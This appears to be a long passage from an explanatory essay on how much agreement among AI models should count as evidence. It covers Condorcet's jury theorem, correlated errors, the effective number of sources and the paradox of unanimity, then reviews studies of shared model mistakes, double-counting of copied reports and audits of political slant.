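Lineage also helps only if the recipient uses it. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving two small language models invented evidence reports, each marked as a new observation or a repeat of an earlier one. By Bayes's rule, a repeat should change nothing. Yet after ordinary training on the correct probabilities, eight repeats still shifted the models' answers enough to take a belief from 50% to about 73%. Training that directly penalised such shifts reduced them by about 90%, and the models still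 responded to new observations.

### Condorcet's jury theorem and correlated votes

The most famous argument for asking many sources is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies when a question has two possible answers and each voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, independently of the others. As the (odd) number of voters grows, the majority becomes more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. If each voter is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 90% of the time with three voters and 98% of the time with nine.

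Independence requires more than voters not influencing one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls it a tempting mistake to think otherwise. Even if a secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, they may all have heard the same lying witness.

When voters share evidence, adding more voters cannot correct an error in it. In the example with the shared draw, the majority's chance of being right rises towards 98% if *c* is 0.1 and towards 88% if *c* is 0.6, but no higher, because the shared draw is wrong one time in five.

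The effect of dependence on a majority varies with its form. Boland, Proschan and Tong (1989), in *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems*, introduced two models of dependent voters. In a classic version, every other voter copies an opinion leader with some probability. If everyone's own judgment is right 80% of the time, a follower of a mistaken leader is right only when she doesn't copy and judges correctly. At a copying rate of 37.5%, the chance of that is one half. Below this rate, a large enough group will outvote a mistaken leader, and Condorcet's conclusion still holds. Above it, the majority repeats the leader's mistakes and is right only 80% of the time, however large the group.

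Ladha (1991), in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes*, took up the same problem, and later work following Ladha measures dependence by the correlation between each pair of voters. A correlation of 0 means that one voter's errors give no information about another's, and a correlation of 1 means that the two are always right or wrong together. More generally, Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, shows that a very large group can still reach the truth under a suitable voting rule if the average covariance (a measure of how far voters vary together) becomes small as the group grows. This condition is plausible for a nation of voters who each know a few neighbours, but less so for AI products, since the tenth product a user tries may well run on the same base model as the first.

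Pairwise correlation doesn't settle the matter either. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives an example in which three advisers are each right 70% of the time. All three are right on 50% of questions, exactly two are right on 30%, and none is right on 20%. The correlation between any two advisers is about 0.52, yet the majority is right 80% of the time, slightly more than the 78.4% for independent advisers. But when these three advisers agree, they are right only 71% of the time, compared with 93% for independent ones. A user who sees the votes needs to know how reliable each pattern of votes is, because high overall accuracy for the majority can hide lower accuracy when the advisers are unanimous, which is when she feels safest.

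### The effective number of sources

Researchers often summarise dependence in one figure, the effective number of sources. If *n* sources have an average pairwise correlation of ρ, it is

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) credits this formula to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. It follows from the variance of an average. When *n* independent estimates each have variance *v* (the typical error, squared), their average has variance *v*/*n*. If the estimates have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*, the same as for a smaller number of independent estimates, called the effective number. As *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.5 even a thousand sources are worth no more than two independent ones. For AI models that grade other models' answers, *SynthAVE* (2026) puts 21 judges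 at about 2.6 effective votes, and Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts nine judges at two.

If the assistants again share a slant of 10 points and have random errors of about 6, but the user doesn't know which way the slant runs, the correlation between their errors is 10²/(10² + 6²), or about 0.74. Their answers together are then worth at most 1.36 independent sources, however many assistants the user asks. One answer is typically off by 11.7 points, the average of three by 10.6, and the average of a hundred by just over 10.

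Bara shows that the formula is exact for estimates of this kind if the errors are normally distributed and all sources are equally accurate and equally correlated. He tested the idea on a small language model that estimated the revenue of fictional companies from somewhat inaccurate memos. When 32 estimates came from the same memo, a method that treated them as independent produced "95%" ranges that contained the true revenue only 26% of the time. The ranges from a method that allowed for the shared memo did so 85% to 94% of the time, depending on the number of estimates. When each of 16 estimates came from its own memo, both methods reached 93%, so the shared memo, rather than the number of estimates, caused the overconfidence.

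Raising the odds from one source to the power of the effective number gives the wrong answer in Bayes's rule. In the example of three models that are each right 80% of the time, the correlation ρ equals *c*, so at *c* = 0.1 the effective number is 2.5. One model gives odds of 4 to 1, and 4 to the power 2.5 is 32, which means odds of 32 to 1, or a probability of 97%. The correct figure, from the table, is 95%.

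The error grows much larger with more models. If a hundred such models all say "yes", the effective number is about 9.2, and the shortcut gives odds of more than 300,000 to 1. The correct odds are 4 to 1. A hundred independent models that are each right 80% of the time would all agree only about twice in ten billion tries, so these models must have repeated a shared draw, which is right 80% of the time.

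The effective number describes how precise an average is across all the ways the answers might have come out. But how much a belief should change depends on how probable the actual pattern of answers would be if the claim were true and if it were false.

### When unanimity is a bad sign

In the example of the hundred models, with *c* at 0.1, a unanimous "yes" from three models should bring the user's confidence to 95.2%, and one from four models to 95.4%. After that, more agreement should lower her confidence, to 90% with ten unanimous models and 82% with twenty.

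This is the paradox of unanimity, which Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analyse in *Too good to be true*. Their simplest case is a Roman pot found in Britain that is equally likely to have come from Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for British clay is wrong 30% of the time, so the archaeologists repeat it. But 1% of pots come from makers who added the trace element that the test detects. Those pots test positive 90% of the time, wherever they came from.

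The first few positive results make British origin more likely, and its probability peaks at about 95% after five. But a test that is right only 70% of the time should produce some negatives, so as the unbroken run of positives grows, it becomes more likely that the pot is one of the contaminated ones, whose origin the test can't show. By Gunn and colleagues' formula, the probability of British origin is about 62% after twenty positives out of twenty, and it falls towards 50% with further positives.

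Gunn and colleagues then apply this to police identity parades. Experiments suggest that a witness picks out a guilty suspect about 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. If 1% of parades are so badly run that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95% certain. Confidence in guilt is highest with three witnesses and falls to about 52% with thirteen. Even if only one parade in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

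Gunn and colleagues find a precedent in ancient Jewish law, under which a defendant in a capital case went free if the judges of the Sanhedrin voted unanimously to convict. The Talmud's explanation is that the court must put off the sentence in the hope of finding new arguments for the defence. Gunn and colleagues argue that the rule also makes statistical sense, because unanimity among 23 judges suggests that something has gone wrong with the trial. They warn against taking their exact figures seriously, since judges talk to one another and so don't vote independently.

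The AI equivalent of a contaminated pot is a question on which every maker has trained or instructed its model towards the same answer. Users rarely know which questions these are, but even a small chance that a question is one of them limits how strongly agreement between assistants can support an answer.

The paradox arises only when sources would normally disagree quite often. If each witness were right 99% of the time, ten witnesses would usually agree, and with the same 1% of biased parades, the probability of guilt when they all agreed would be more than 99%. Unanimity among assistants is therefore suspicious on hard or contested questions, where honest sources ought to differ, but not on questions like the boiling point of water.

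The failure also has to remove most of the information. Gunn and colleagues consider a contaminated test that still works a little. As the results come in, contamination looks more likely and confidence falls, but it later recovers because enough results from a weak test can still establish where the pot was made.

### Why good advisers still split

The reverse mistake is to treat disagreement as a sign that the advisers are bad. Sasahara and colleagues start from Condorcet's ideal conditions, with *K* independent advisers who are each right with probability *p*. They call it visible dissent when at least two advisers are on each side, so that a lone dissenter doesn't count. Writing *q* for 1 − *p*, its probability is

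1 − *q*^(*K*−1)(*Kp* + *q*) − *p*^(*K*−1)(*Kq* + *p*)

The two terms after the 1 are the probabilities that at most one adviser is right and that at most one is wrong. Both shrink as *K* grows, so a large enough panel will almost always split. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but the panel still splits on about 61% of questions.

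With less accurate advisers, splits eventually become more common than correct majorities. This starts at 14 advisers if each is right 70% of the time and at 6 if each is right 60% of the time, but it never happens if each is right at least 80% of the time. The chance of a nearly unanimous panel shrinks roughly like *p*^*K*, and the chance of a wrong majority shrinks roughly like (4*pq*)^(*K*/2). The 80% boundary is where these shrink equally fast, at *p* = 4*q*, or *p* = 0.8.

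The size of the split still matters. Before anyone votes, a panel of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time has a 93.8% chance of producing a correct majority. If the vote is 8 to 6, the chance that the majority is right falls to 84.5%. By List's rule, only the margin of two counts, so this vote is exactly as strong as evidence from two independent advisers who agree. A user is right to trust the panel less after a narrow vote, but she would go too far if she concluded that the panel had failed.

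Advisers who rarely disagree may not be independent. In simulations with the same 14 advisers, Sasahara and colleagues found that independent advisers split on about 95% of questions, moderately correlated ones on 82.5%, and strongly correlated ones on 63%. All 14 were wrong together about once in 20 million questions when independent, once in 2,000 with moderate correlation, and once in 66 with strong correlation. A low rate of splits doesn't prove dependence, because easy questions also produce agreement. Sasahara and colleagues also give an unusual case in which correlated advisers split more often than independent ones. They haven't yet tested the method on real panels.

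### Yes-or-no questions and open-ended ones

Agreement between two sources can be stronger evidence on an open-ended question, such as the year of a treaty or the name of a surveyor, than on a yes-or-no question, where two wrong sources must give the same answer. Sources that are wrong on an open-ended question can give different answers.

If two independent models are each right 80% of the time, they are both right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%. On a yes-or-no question where the user starts at even odds, an answer they agree on is right with probability 0.64/0.68, or 94%. If there are instead ten possible wrong answers, all equally likely to be given, two wrong models agree only one time in ten. For a user who starts out considering all eleven answers equally likely, an agreed answer is then right with probability 0.64/0.644, or 99.4%. In both cases, one model's answer alone has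 an 80% chance of being right.

Even weak sources can be useful when they agree on an open-ended question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a version of Condorcet's theorem for several options, in which the most popular answer in a large group is almost certain to be right as long as each voter is more likely to choose the right answer than any particular wrong one. If two independent models are each right only 40% of the time and spread their errors evenly over the same six wrong answers, they are right 73% of the time when they agree.

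This advantage depends on different models making different errors. If nine out of ten wrong answers are the same popular mistake, the chance that an agreed answer is right falls from 99.4% to about 95% on average for models that are right 80% of the time, which is little better than on a yes-or-no question. Shared lineage also removes most of the advantage, because two copies of one model will give the same wrong year as readily as the same wrong "yes". If two models that are each right 80% of the time repeat a shared draw with probability 0.6, an agreed answer is right 84% of the time on a yes-or-no question and 86% of the time on an open-ended one.

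The student could therefore ask each assistant which country the map assigns the islet to, on what date and in whose survey, rather than whether the map marks it as Greek. If the assistants agree on the details, she should check whether they all took them from the same web page. If they agree on a detail she knows is wrong, the shared error is evidence of a common source. If a question has ten equally tempting wrong answers, two models that get it wrong independently will give the same answer a tenth of the time, so a shared mistake is ten times as likely if they copied.

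### What the formulas cannot supply

All these results depend on figures that users seldom have. The student may know that her assistant leans towards Greece, but nobody has told her that it says "yes" 60% of the time when the correct answer is "no". If that rate were 30%, a "yes" should bring her confidence to 76%, and if it were 90%, to only 51%.

If she gets only one answer, she can use an average. Suppose she thinks the rate is equally likely to be 30% or 90%. The average is 60%, and a single "yes" still raises her belief to 61%. But if she asks several assistants that share this unknown slant, using the average makes her too confident. Two yeses should raise her belief to 67%, rather than the 71% she would get from a rate fixed at 60%. Ten should raise it to 77%, rather than 99%. Each further "yes" makes a large slant more likely, which weakens the evidence from all the others.

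Huang and colleagues similarly discount a short track record. If a source has been right eight times and wrong twice, a single "yes" from it supports 75% confidence, not 80%, because ten answers are too few to establish its accuracy. Two separate observations from the source support 88% confidence, slightly less than the 90% they would support if its accuracy were known to be 75%.

An accuracy rate from a published test is also a problem because it averages over easy and hard questions. Sasahara and colleagues compare two sets of questions on which advisers are right 70% of the time on average. If every question is equally hard, the majority of 14 independent advisers is right 94% of the time. If advisers are right 51% of the time on half the questions and 89% on the other half, the majority is right only 76% of the time. A user can't tell from the average whether her question is easy or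 hard, though a contested question about national territory is probably hard.

Condorcet's theorem and Bayes's rule, as used here, assume that one answer is correct whatever the sources say, but some questions have no fact to settle them. Sasahara and colleagues exclude questions such as whether a policy is fair, and warn that a system which treats such a question as settled can hide legitimate disagreement from its users. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is more open to moral and political questions having correct answers, and points out that often the problem is an ambiguous question. Which country has "the better claim" to the islets could mean which claim a court would uphold, or which outcome would be fairer to the people who fish there. The student can use the formulas to judge whether a treaty names the islets, but before using them to decide how much a treaty should count against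 long occupation, she has to choose a standard, such as current international law, by which an answer could be right or wrong.

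## Tests of whether different models make the same mistakes

To measure how often models get the same questions wrong, researchers can give many models a test and mark their answers against a key. The results vary a lot, partly because the models' errors overlap more on some subjects than on others, and partly because researchers don't all measure the same thing.

### Ways to measure overlap

The simplest measure is how often two models give the same answer, but this mostly reflects how accurate they are. For example, if two models make unrelated errors on four-option questions and each is right 95% of the time, they agree on about 90% of the questions, nearly always because both are right. If each is right only 60% of the time, they agree on about 41%, even though their errors are still unrelated.

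Kim and colleagues therefore look only at the questions that both models get wrong, and count how often they choose the same wrong option. With four options, random choices among the three wrong ones would match a third of the time. A higher figure doesn't prove that two models are related, because one wrong option may be more plausible than the others. The cause hardly matters to a user, since agreement on a wrong answer is misleading either way. But the measure leaves out how often both models are wrong.

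Error correlation, the ρ in the formula for the effective number of sources, includes that. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show what the correlation implies when two models judge whether claims are true. If they accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

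*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance. Two models that each accept 10% of false claims would both accept the same false claim 1% of the time if their errors were independent, and about 6% of the time if the correlation between their errors were 0.56.

Other studies report how much a majority vote among models improves results, which depends heavily on what the vote is compared with. A vote can do better than the average model in the group and still do worse than the best one. It can also do better than repeated answers from a single model, which is a separate comparison. Much of the apparent conflict between studies comes from their using different comparisons.

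### How much the errors overlap

Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, using 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% expected from random choices.

Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but on Helm, accuracy made a bigger difference. Two models from one company agreed on wrong answers about 2 points more often than other pairs, while a model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with others about 5.5 points more often. Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a different measure. According to Kim and colleagues, that measure corrects for accuracy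 and uses the probability a model gives to each option, not only its final choice.

This overlap is a problem for anyone who asks one model to check another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers instead of the answer key, the weaker models looked better than they were, because the judging model had made many of the same mistakes and marked them correct.

More recent tests find similar overlap. For *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli asked nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and that answer was wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Telling the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation between their errors from 0.39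 to 0.46.

"Wrong" here means different from the majority of 100 human annotators, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which the annotators were divided. Some of the errors may therefore be defensible readings, but that can't fully explain the shared errors. On the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested whether AI judges make the same errors when picking the better of two responses. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4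 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

Mistakes in the answer key can also produce this result, so it doesn't necessarily show that better models think more alike. Suppose two models make independent errors on 5% of yes-or-no questions, and the key is wrong on 3%. Where the key is wrong, both models will usually be right, so the researcher will mark both wrong. This alone produces an error correlation of about 0.33. The more accurate the models, the larger the share of their apparent errors that are actually mistakes in the key. Hossain and colleagues found that reversing up to 10% of the labels at random barely changed the correlation, but they tried this on the small models, which are wrong so often that a few bad labels make little difference.

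On a second set of 300 pairs, about safety, the same three models matched the labels only 71% of the time, and the correlation between their errors was 0.60. Bad labels seem less likely to explain so much overlap, unless the models all apply a standard that the annotators didn't.

The highest correlation comes from forecasting, but it is the hardest to interpret. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and leaving out questions whose answers they had probably seen in training made no real difference. Spiro concludes that the three models are in effect "a single oracle with noise".

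Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, counted as 0 or 1, so every model's error on a question contains the same outcome. This can make errors correlate even when the forecasts are unrelated. If half of the events happen, and two forecasters choose random figures around 50% with a standard deviation of 27 points, independently of each other and of the events, their errors will have a correlation of about 0.77. A better sign of shared error in Spiro's data is that all three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 points on average.

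### Whether a different company helps

Most of the benefit of asking a second model seems to come from using any different model, even one from the same company. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, measured an error correlation of 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models of one family and 0.47 between models of different families. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a larger drop, from 0.80 for repeated answers to 0.42 for different models of similar accuracy. Chen also found that the correlations for same-company and different-company pairs differed by only 0.02 on hard questions and 0.07 on easier ones.

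Hossain and colleagues likewise found almost the same correlation between leading models from different companies (0.42) as among Google's Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between leading models and small open ones was only 0.07. In Kohli's panel, Claude and Gemini were the most similar pair.

Even when pairing models from different families lowers the correlation between their errors, it can do little to reduce the mistakes they share. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families on true and false claims. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity rather than its text. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes classified as true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly.

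By their formula, if two models each accept 10% of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts the share that both accept from 4.2% to 3.3%. Choosing two models that each accept 8% would have about the same effect at the original correlation. A user who switches to a less accurate model for variety can easily lose more from the lower accuracy than she gains from the lower correlation.

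### Questions that every model gets wrong

Chen argues that pairwise correlation doesn't show how often all models fail, which is what matters most to someone with many to choose from. Chen tested 67 models from 21 companies, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 330 maths problems that weren't multiple-choice, every model failed the same 17, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs would have predicted about 2%. This gap didn't appear with only two models, but it widened as Chen added more.

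The likely reason is that every model gets the same few questions wrong. Chen proves that pairwise correlations aren't enough to determine how many such questions there are, even when combined with each model's accuracy.

The question format also affects whether models appear to make the same mistakes. Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions, once with multiple-choice options and once without. With options, every question was answered correctly by at least one model, but without them, there were 10 that no model got right. When dozens of models guess among a few options, at least one is likely to be right by luck, so the multiple-choice result is weak evidence of how much the models have in common.

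Chen counts how often every model is wrong, not how often they all give the *same* wrong answer, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that agreement is stronger evidence on open-ended questions.

Liu measured how often a whole panel agrees on one wrong answer, which is the more dangerous case. The four models on the panel (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) never all gave the same wrong answer on 60 problems from a mathematics competition, but they did on 0.4% of a larger set of maths problems. On that larger set, a unanimous answer was right 99.5% of the time.

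Unanimous answers were right only 77% of the time on graduate-level science and 70% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. Liu traced the science errors to conventions that every model had applied, such as giving a quantity in the textbook's usual unit. Liu attributes the MMLU-Pro result to the test's ten-option format, arguing that it forces wrong answers to coincide. This explanation isn't very convincing, because the science test has only four options, which leaves less room for wrong answers to differ. Shared misconceptions or errors in the answer key seem at least as likely.

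The difference between subjects makes sense because an arithmetic slip can produce almost any number, so models that slip separately rarely give the same wrong answer, whereas models that have learned the same misconception do. Historical and political questions are probably more like the science test than the maths one, since much of what people repeat about them comes from the same few accounts.

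### When combining models helps

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions without web access. The models' majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote often failed to select it.

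The majority vote was more accurate than 11 of the 15 models. The models were right only about 75% of the time on average, and someone who picked one at random would have gained nearly ten percentage points, on average, by taking the vote instead. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, which is true for someone who already knows that Gemini is the best model for Colombian law.

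Liu's results are compatible with this, although they appear to show the opposite. Liu had Qwen3-235B attempt each problem twelve times and then compared ways of choosing among its answers. On 30 competition problems, the most common answer was right 36.7% of the time. The answer that the panel of four models favoured was right 56.7% of the time, the highest rate possible with those twelve attempts. On 674 olympiad problems, using the panel instead of the most common answer raised the rate from 65.4% to 72.6%. On science problems, the gain was small enough to be due to chance.

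Liu shows that four models are better than one model asked repeatedly, but doesn't show that they are better than the best of the four. Liu concedes that a vote doesn't beat the strongest member when the members differ greatly in strength. The size of the gains is also uncertain, because something in Liu's set-up may have held the models back. Even with the panel's help, only 36% of the science answers were right, whereas Chen's models averaged 66% on multiple-choice questions from the same test.

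In *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, Kallem (2026) used three small open models and beat the best single model by 4.6 points on average over four tests. Kallem trained a separate program, on thousands of questions with known answers, to predict which response was right from such things as how similar the responses were and how reliable each model had been. A plain vote among the three models scored lower than the best one on all four tests. On some questions where a model could choose either a popular falsehood or an admission of ignorance, the vote chose the falsehood 36% of the time, the best single model 34% and the trained program 26%.

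The table gives the percentage of questions each approach got right. For Kallem's tests, the average is the result of picking one of the three models at random.

| Test | Average model | Majority vote | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian law, 15 models (Manrique and colleagues) | 74.6 | 84.3 | 90.5 |
| Relations between sentences, 9 models (*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) | 67.5 | 72.0 | 71.8 |
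| Four mixed tests, 3 small models (Kallem) | 45.0 | 52.2 | 55.6 |
| Picking the better response, GPT, Claude and Grok (Hossain and colleagues) | 92 | 93.3 | 93 |

The vote beats the average model in every row but doesn't clearly beat the best model in any of them. A vote can also do worse than the average. On the safety pairs, the vote of GPT, Claude and Grok was right 68% of the time, while the three models averaged 71%.

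A majority vote can be less accurate than the best model even when the models' errors are independent. If one model is right 90% of the time and two others 70%, a vote of the three with independent errors is right only 87% of the time, because the two weaker models sometimes outvote the stronger one. With 15 models, losing to the best one is stronger evidence of shared errors. If the models in the Colombian test had erred independently and every question had been equally hard, the vote would have been right about 98% of the time.

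Chen tested all 455 ways of choosing three models from a group of 15. On average, the three models' vote scored 10 points lower than the best of the three on hard questions and 2 points lower on easier ones. But when Chen compared three different models of similar accuracy with three repeated answers from the best of them, the different models scored 2.7 points higher on average. On maths problems, where the models' errors overlapped more, the advantage was smaller and could have been due to chance.

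Combining models therefore helps most when they are about equally good and their wrong answers on the subject tend to differ, or when the user has no idea which model is best. A user who does know usually does better to use that model and treat disagreement from the others as a warning. Trying to guess which model suits each question is probably not worthwhile. When Chen gave GPT-5-mini a summary of every model's strengths and had it choose one for each question, it chose the same model every time.

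### Whether models count copied reports twice

Someone who asks an assistant to summarise ten articles is also combining sources, but she leaves the weighting to the model. If eight of the articles rewrite the same news agency story, the model should give those eight together only slightly more weight than a single article.

Small models often fail to account for reports that share a source. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested models as judges of news claims and found that two of them, Llama 3.2 and phi4, responded to the number of reports and ignored a note that the reports shared a source. Removing the copies before the model saw them worked better, but copies are hard to recognise. A check for new names and quotations caught most rewrites by an AI model, but only 17% of naturally occurring related articles. Removing copies also led Llama 3.2 to accept fewer true claims, because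 repetition had made it more likely to accept those too.

A model may recognise that reports are related without taking this into account. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) describes how models gave too much combined weight to medical papers from the same clinical trial. It also cites a test in which paraphrased repetition could persuade models more than separate supporting documents did.

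Newer models can do much better when told exactly how the reports are related. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave four models puzzles about a yes-or-no fact. Two sources issued three reports each. Each report had a 65% chance of being right, and the prompt stated how far reports from the same source depended on one another. Starting from even odds, six reports that all agree justify 98% confidence if they are independent, but only 78% if each source is repeating itself.

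When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probabilities. Shao and colleagues then told them to count only the earliest report from each source. Both models followed the instruction exactly, and their answers typically moved 21 points away from the correct probability because they had to discard real evidence. The same instruction made the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when the reports were independent and more accurate when they were copies, which suggests that it normally gives copies too much weight.

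Real articles don't state how much they depend on one another, and two newspapers may use the same agency quotations but each send reporters to check them. So a user can't fix the problem by telling her assistant to count each source once. She would do better to ask which articles contain original reporting, and then read those.

### Questions without an answer key

To measure shared error, researchers have to decide which answers are wrong. Maths problems have solutions, and Spiro's events either happened or didn't, but there is no comparable way to mark an answer about which country has the better claim to the islets. When researchers use human judgements as the answer key, an "error" only means that a model disagreed with the annotators. If GPT, Claude and Grok all reject the response that the annotators preferred, the models may share a slant, or the annotators may have one.

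Models' mistakes could overlap more or less on contested questions than on these tests. Every company wants its model to get chemistry right, so the remaining chemistry errors are unintended. A political slant can be deliberate, and companies in different countries choose differently. A Chinese and an American model might therefore share many of their mistakes about chemistry but few of those about Taiwan. The small difference between same-company and cross-company pairs on tests with an answer key is no reason to think the company matters as little for slant.

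Gorbett and colleagues offer a check that doesn't require an answer key. The researcher puts a claim and its opposite to each model separately, for instance that one number is larger than another and that it is smaller. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so if two models each accept both, they share an error. In their tests, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their written answers were false. The check could prove that at least 11% were false, without anyone knowing which ones.

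The check can't catch a model with a steady slant, which accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because its answers never contradict each other. If two assistants always tell the student that Greece has the stronger claim and that Turkey doesn't, both will pass.

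## Audits of which way AI systems lean

To detect a consistent slant, auditors have to compare an assistant's answers with something outside the model, such as the positions of political parties or the opinions of readers. The same model can look neutral or one-sided depending on which comparison they use.

### Questionnaires, writing tasks and graders

The quickest method is to give a model a political questionnaire written for people. In February and March 2026, Danish researchers asked several models to take positions on statements from candidate tests, the quizzes that match voters with politicians. They placed the answers on two scales, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026).

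The main objection is that few people use an assistant the way these audits do. AI as Normal Technology's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* criticises one study for using a prompt so restrictive that ChatGPT never declined to give an opinion. The study also put dozens of questions into one prompt, where earlier answers can influence later ones.

Question format also changes the result. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, on matched political questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. A model's two answers took the same side only 70.6% of the time.

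Writing tasks are closer to ordinary use, but someone has to decide which way each text leans. For *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) collected about 148,000 texts, too many to read, and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash classify them. Two people were to check 540 of its classifications but had not finished when the study appeared.

Human readers can rate answers directly. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Andrew Hall and two co-authors found that users overwhelmingly see some of the most popular models as left-leaning, and that a small change to the prompt made many models' answers more neutral and more trusted. Such ratings measure how readers perceive an answer, so they can't show whether it departs from the evidence.

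Ratings by AI models are cheap and consistent, but they can be consistently wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports that Claude and GPT-5 agreed 92% of the time on whether a pair of answers was even-handed, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. Leading models make many of the same errors when judging, so a shared slant may explain some of the extra agreement. One difference between the graders, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, was that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair as even-handed when one answer sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

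Macmillan-Scott and colleagues compared their AI judges' ratings of 200 answers with ratings by members of their own team. The median rating of three AI judges had a correlation of 0.85 with the human ratings, and the two put an answer on the same side 80.5% of the time. That agreement is enough to detect an average lean across thousands of answers, but not to determine which way a single answer leans.

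### What counts as neutral

Auditors also disagree about what a neutral answer would look like. Anthropic tests whether a model gives equally good help to people on opposite sides. The *Washington Post* tested whether an answer presented arguments from one side or both. Audits that compare answers with party positions treat the middle of a country's politics as neutral.

A model can meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, it might write equally good essays for and against a wealth tax on request, yet give only arguments in favour when asked whether the tax is a good idea.

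Party positions are a useful benchmark because the auditor didn't invent them, but the political centre varies by country. Bruinsma and colleagues found no clear party preference in Sweden, while a similar American study by Röttger and colleagues found that all the models leaned towards the Democrats. Bruinsma and colleagues suggest the results differ partly because Sweden is further left than the United States on matters such as taxes and welfare. The same paragraph about public healthcare could therefore be left-wing by American standards but unremarkable in Sweden.

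None of these standards measures how far an answer departs from what the evidence supports, so a model that correctly reports one-sided evidence can look slanted. This problem matters more for factual questions, such as whether a vaccine is safe, than for questions of value, where evidence settles only part of the dispute.

### Political slant in Sweden and the United States

Bruinsma and colleagues, a team led from Chalmers University of Technology, tested six models in Swedish shortly before the parliamentary election of September 2026. They took 97 policy proposals from three popular voter quizzes, which also record each party's position, and added ten of their own. They combined every proposal with 77 writing tasks, such as a policy brief or a social media post.

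They scored each text from +2, if it gave only arguments for the proposal, to −2, if it gave only arguments against. A balanced text scored 0, and they left refusals out of the average. On a third legal gender, for instance, Grok wrote 11 texts that were entirely in favour, 1 mostly in favour, 25 balanced, 17 mostly against and 20 entirely against, so its position was

(2×11 + 1 − 17 − 2×20) / 74 = −0.46

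The other five models averaged +0.83. Grok was also more conservative than the others on migration and crime. It scored +1.22 on whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, while the others averaged −0.03.

For each model, the table shows on how many of the 107 issues at least half of its texts were balanced, and on how many at least half gave only arguments in favour. The last column shows the model's average correlation with the other five models across all the issues.

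| Model | Mostly balanced | Mostly only in favour | Correlation with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 77 | 2 | 0.77 |
| Gemini | 43 | 27 | 0.82 |
| Claude | 31 | 21 | 0.82 |
| Mistral | 22 | 31 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek | 11 | 38 | 0.81 |
| Grok | 9 | 50 | 0.63 |

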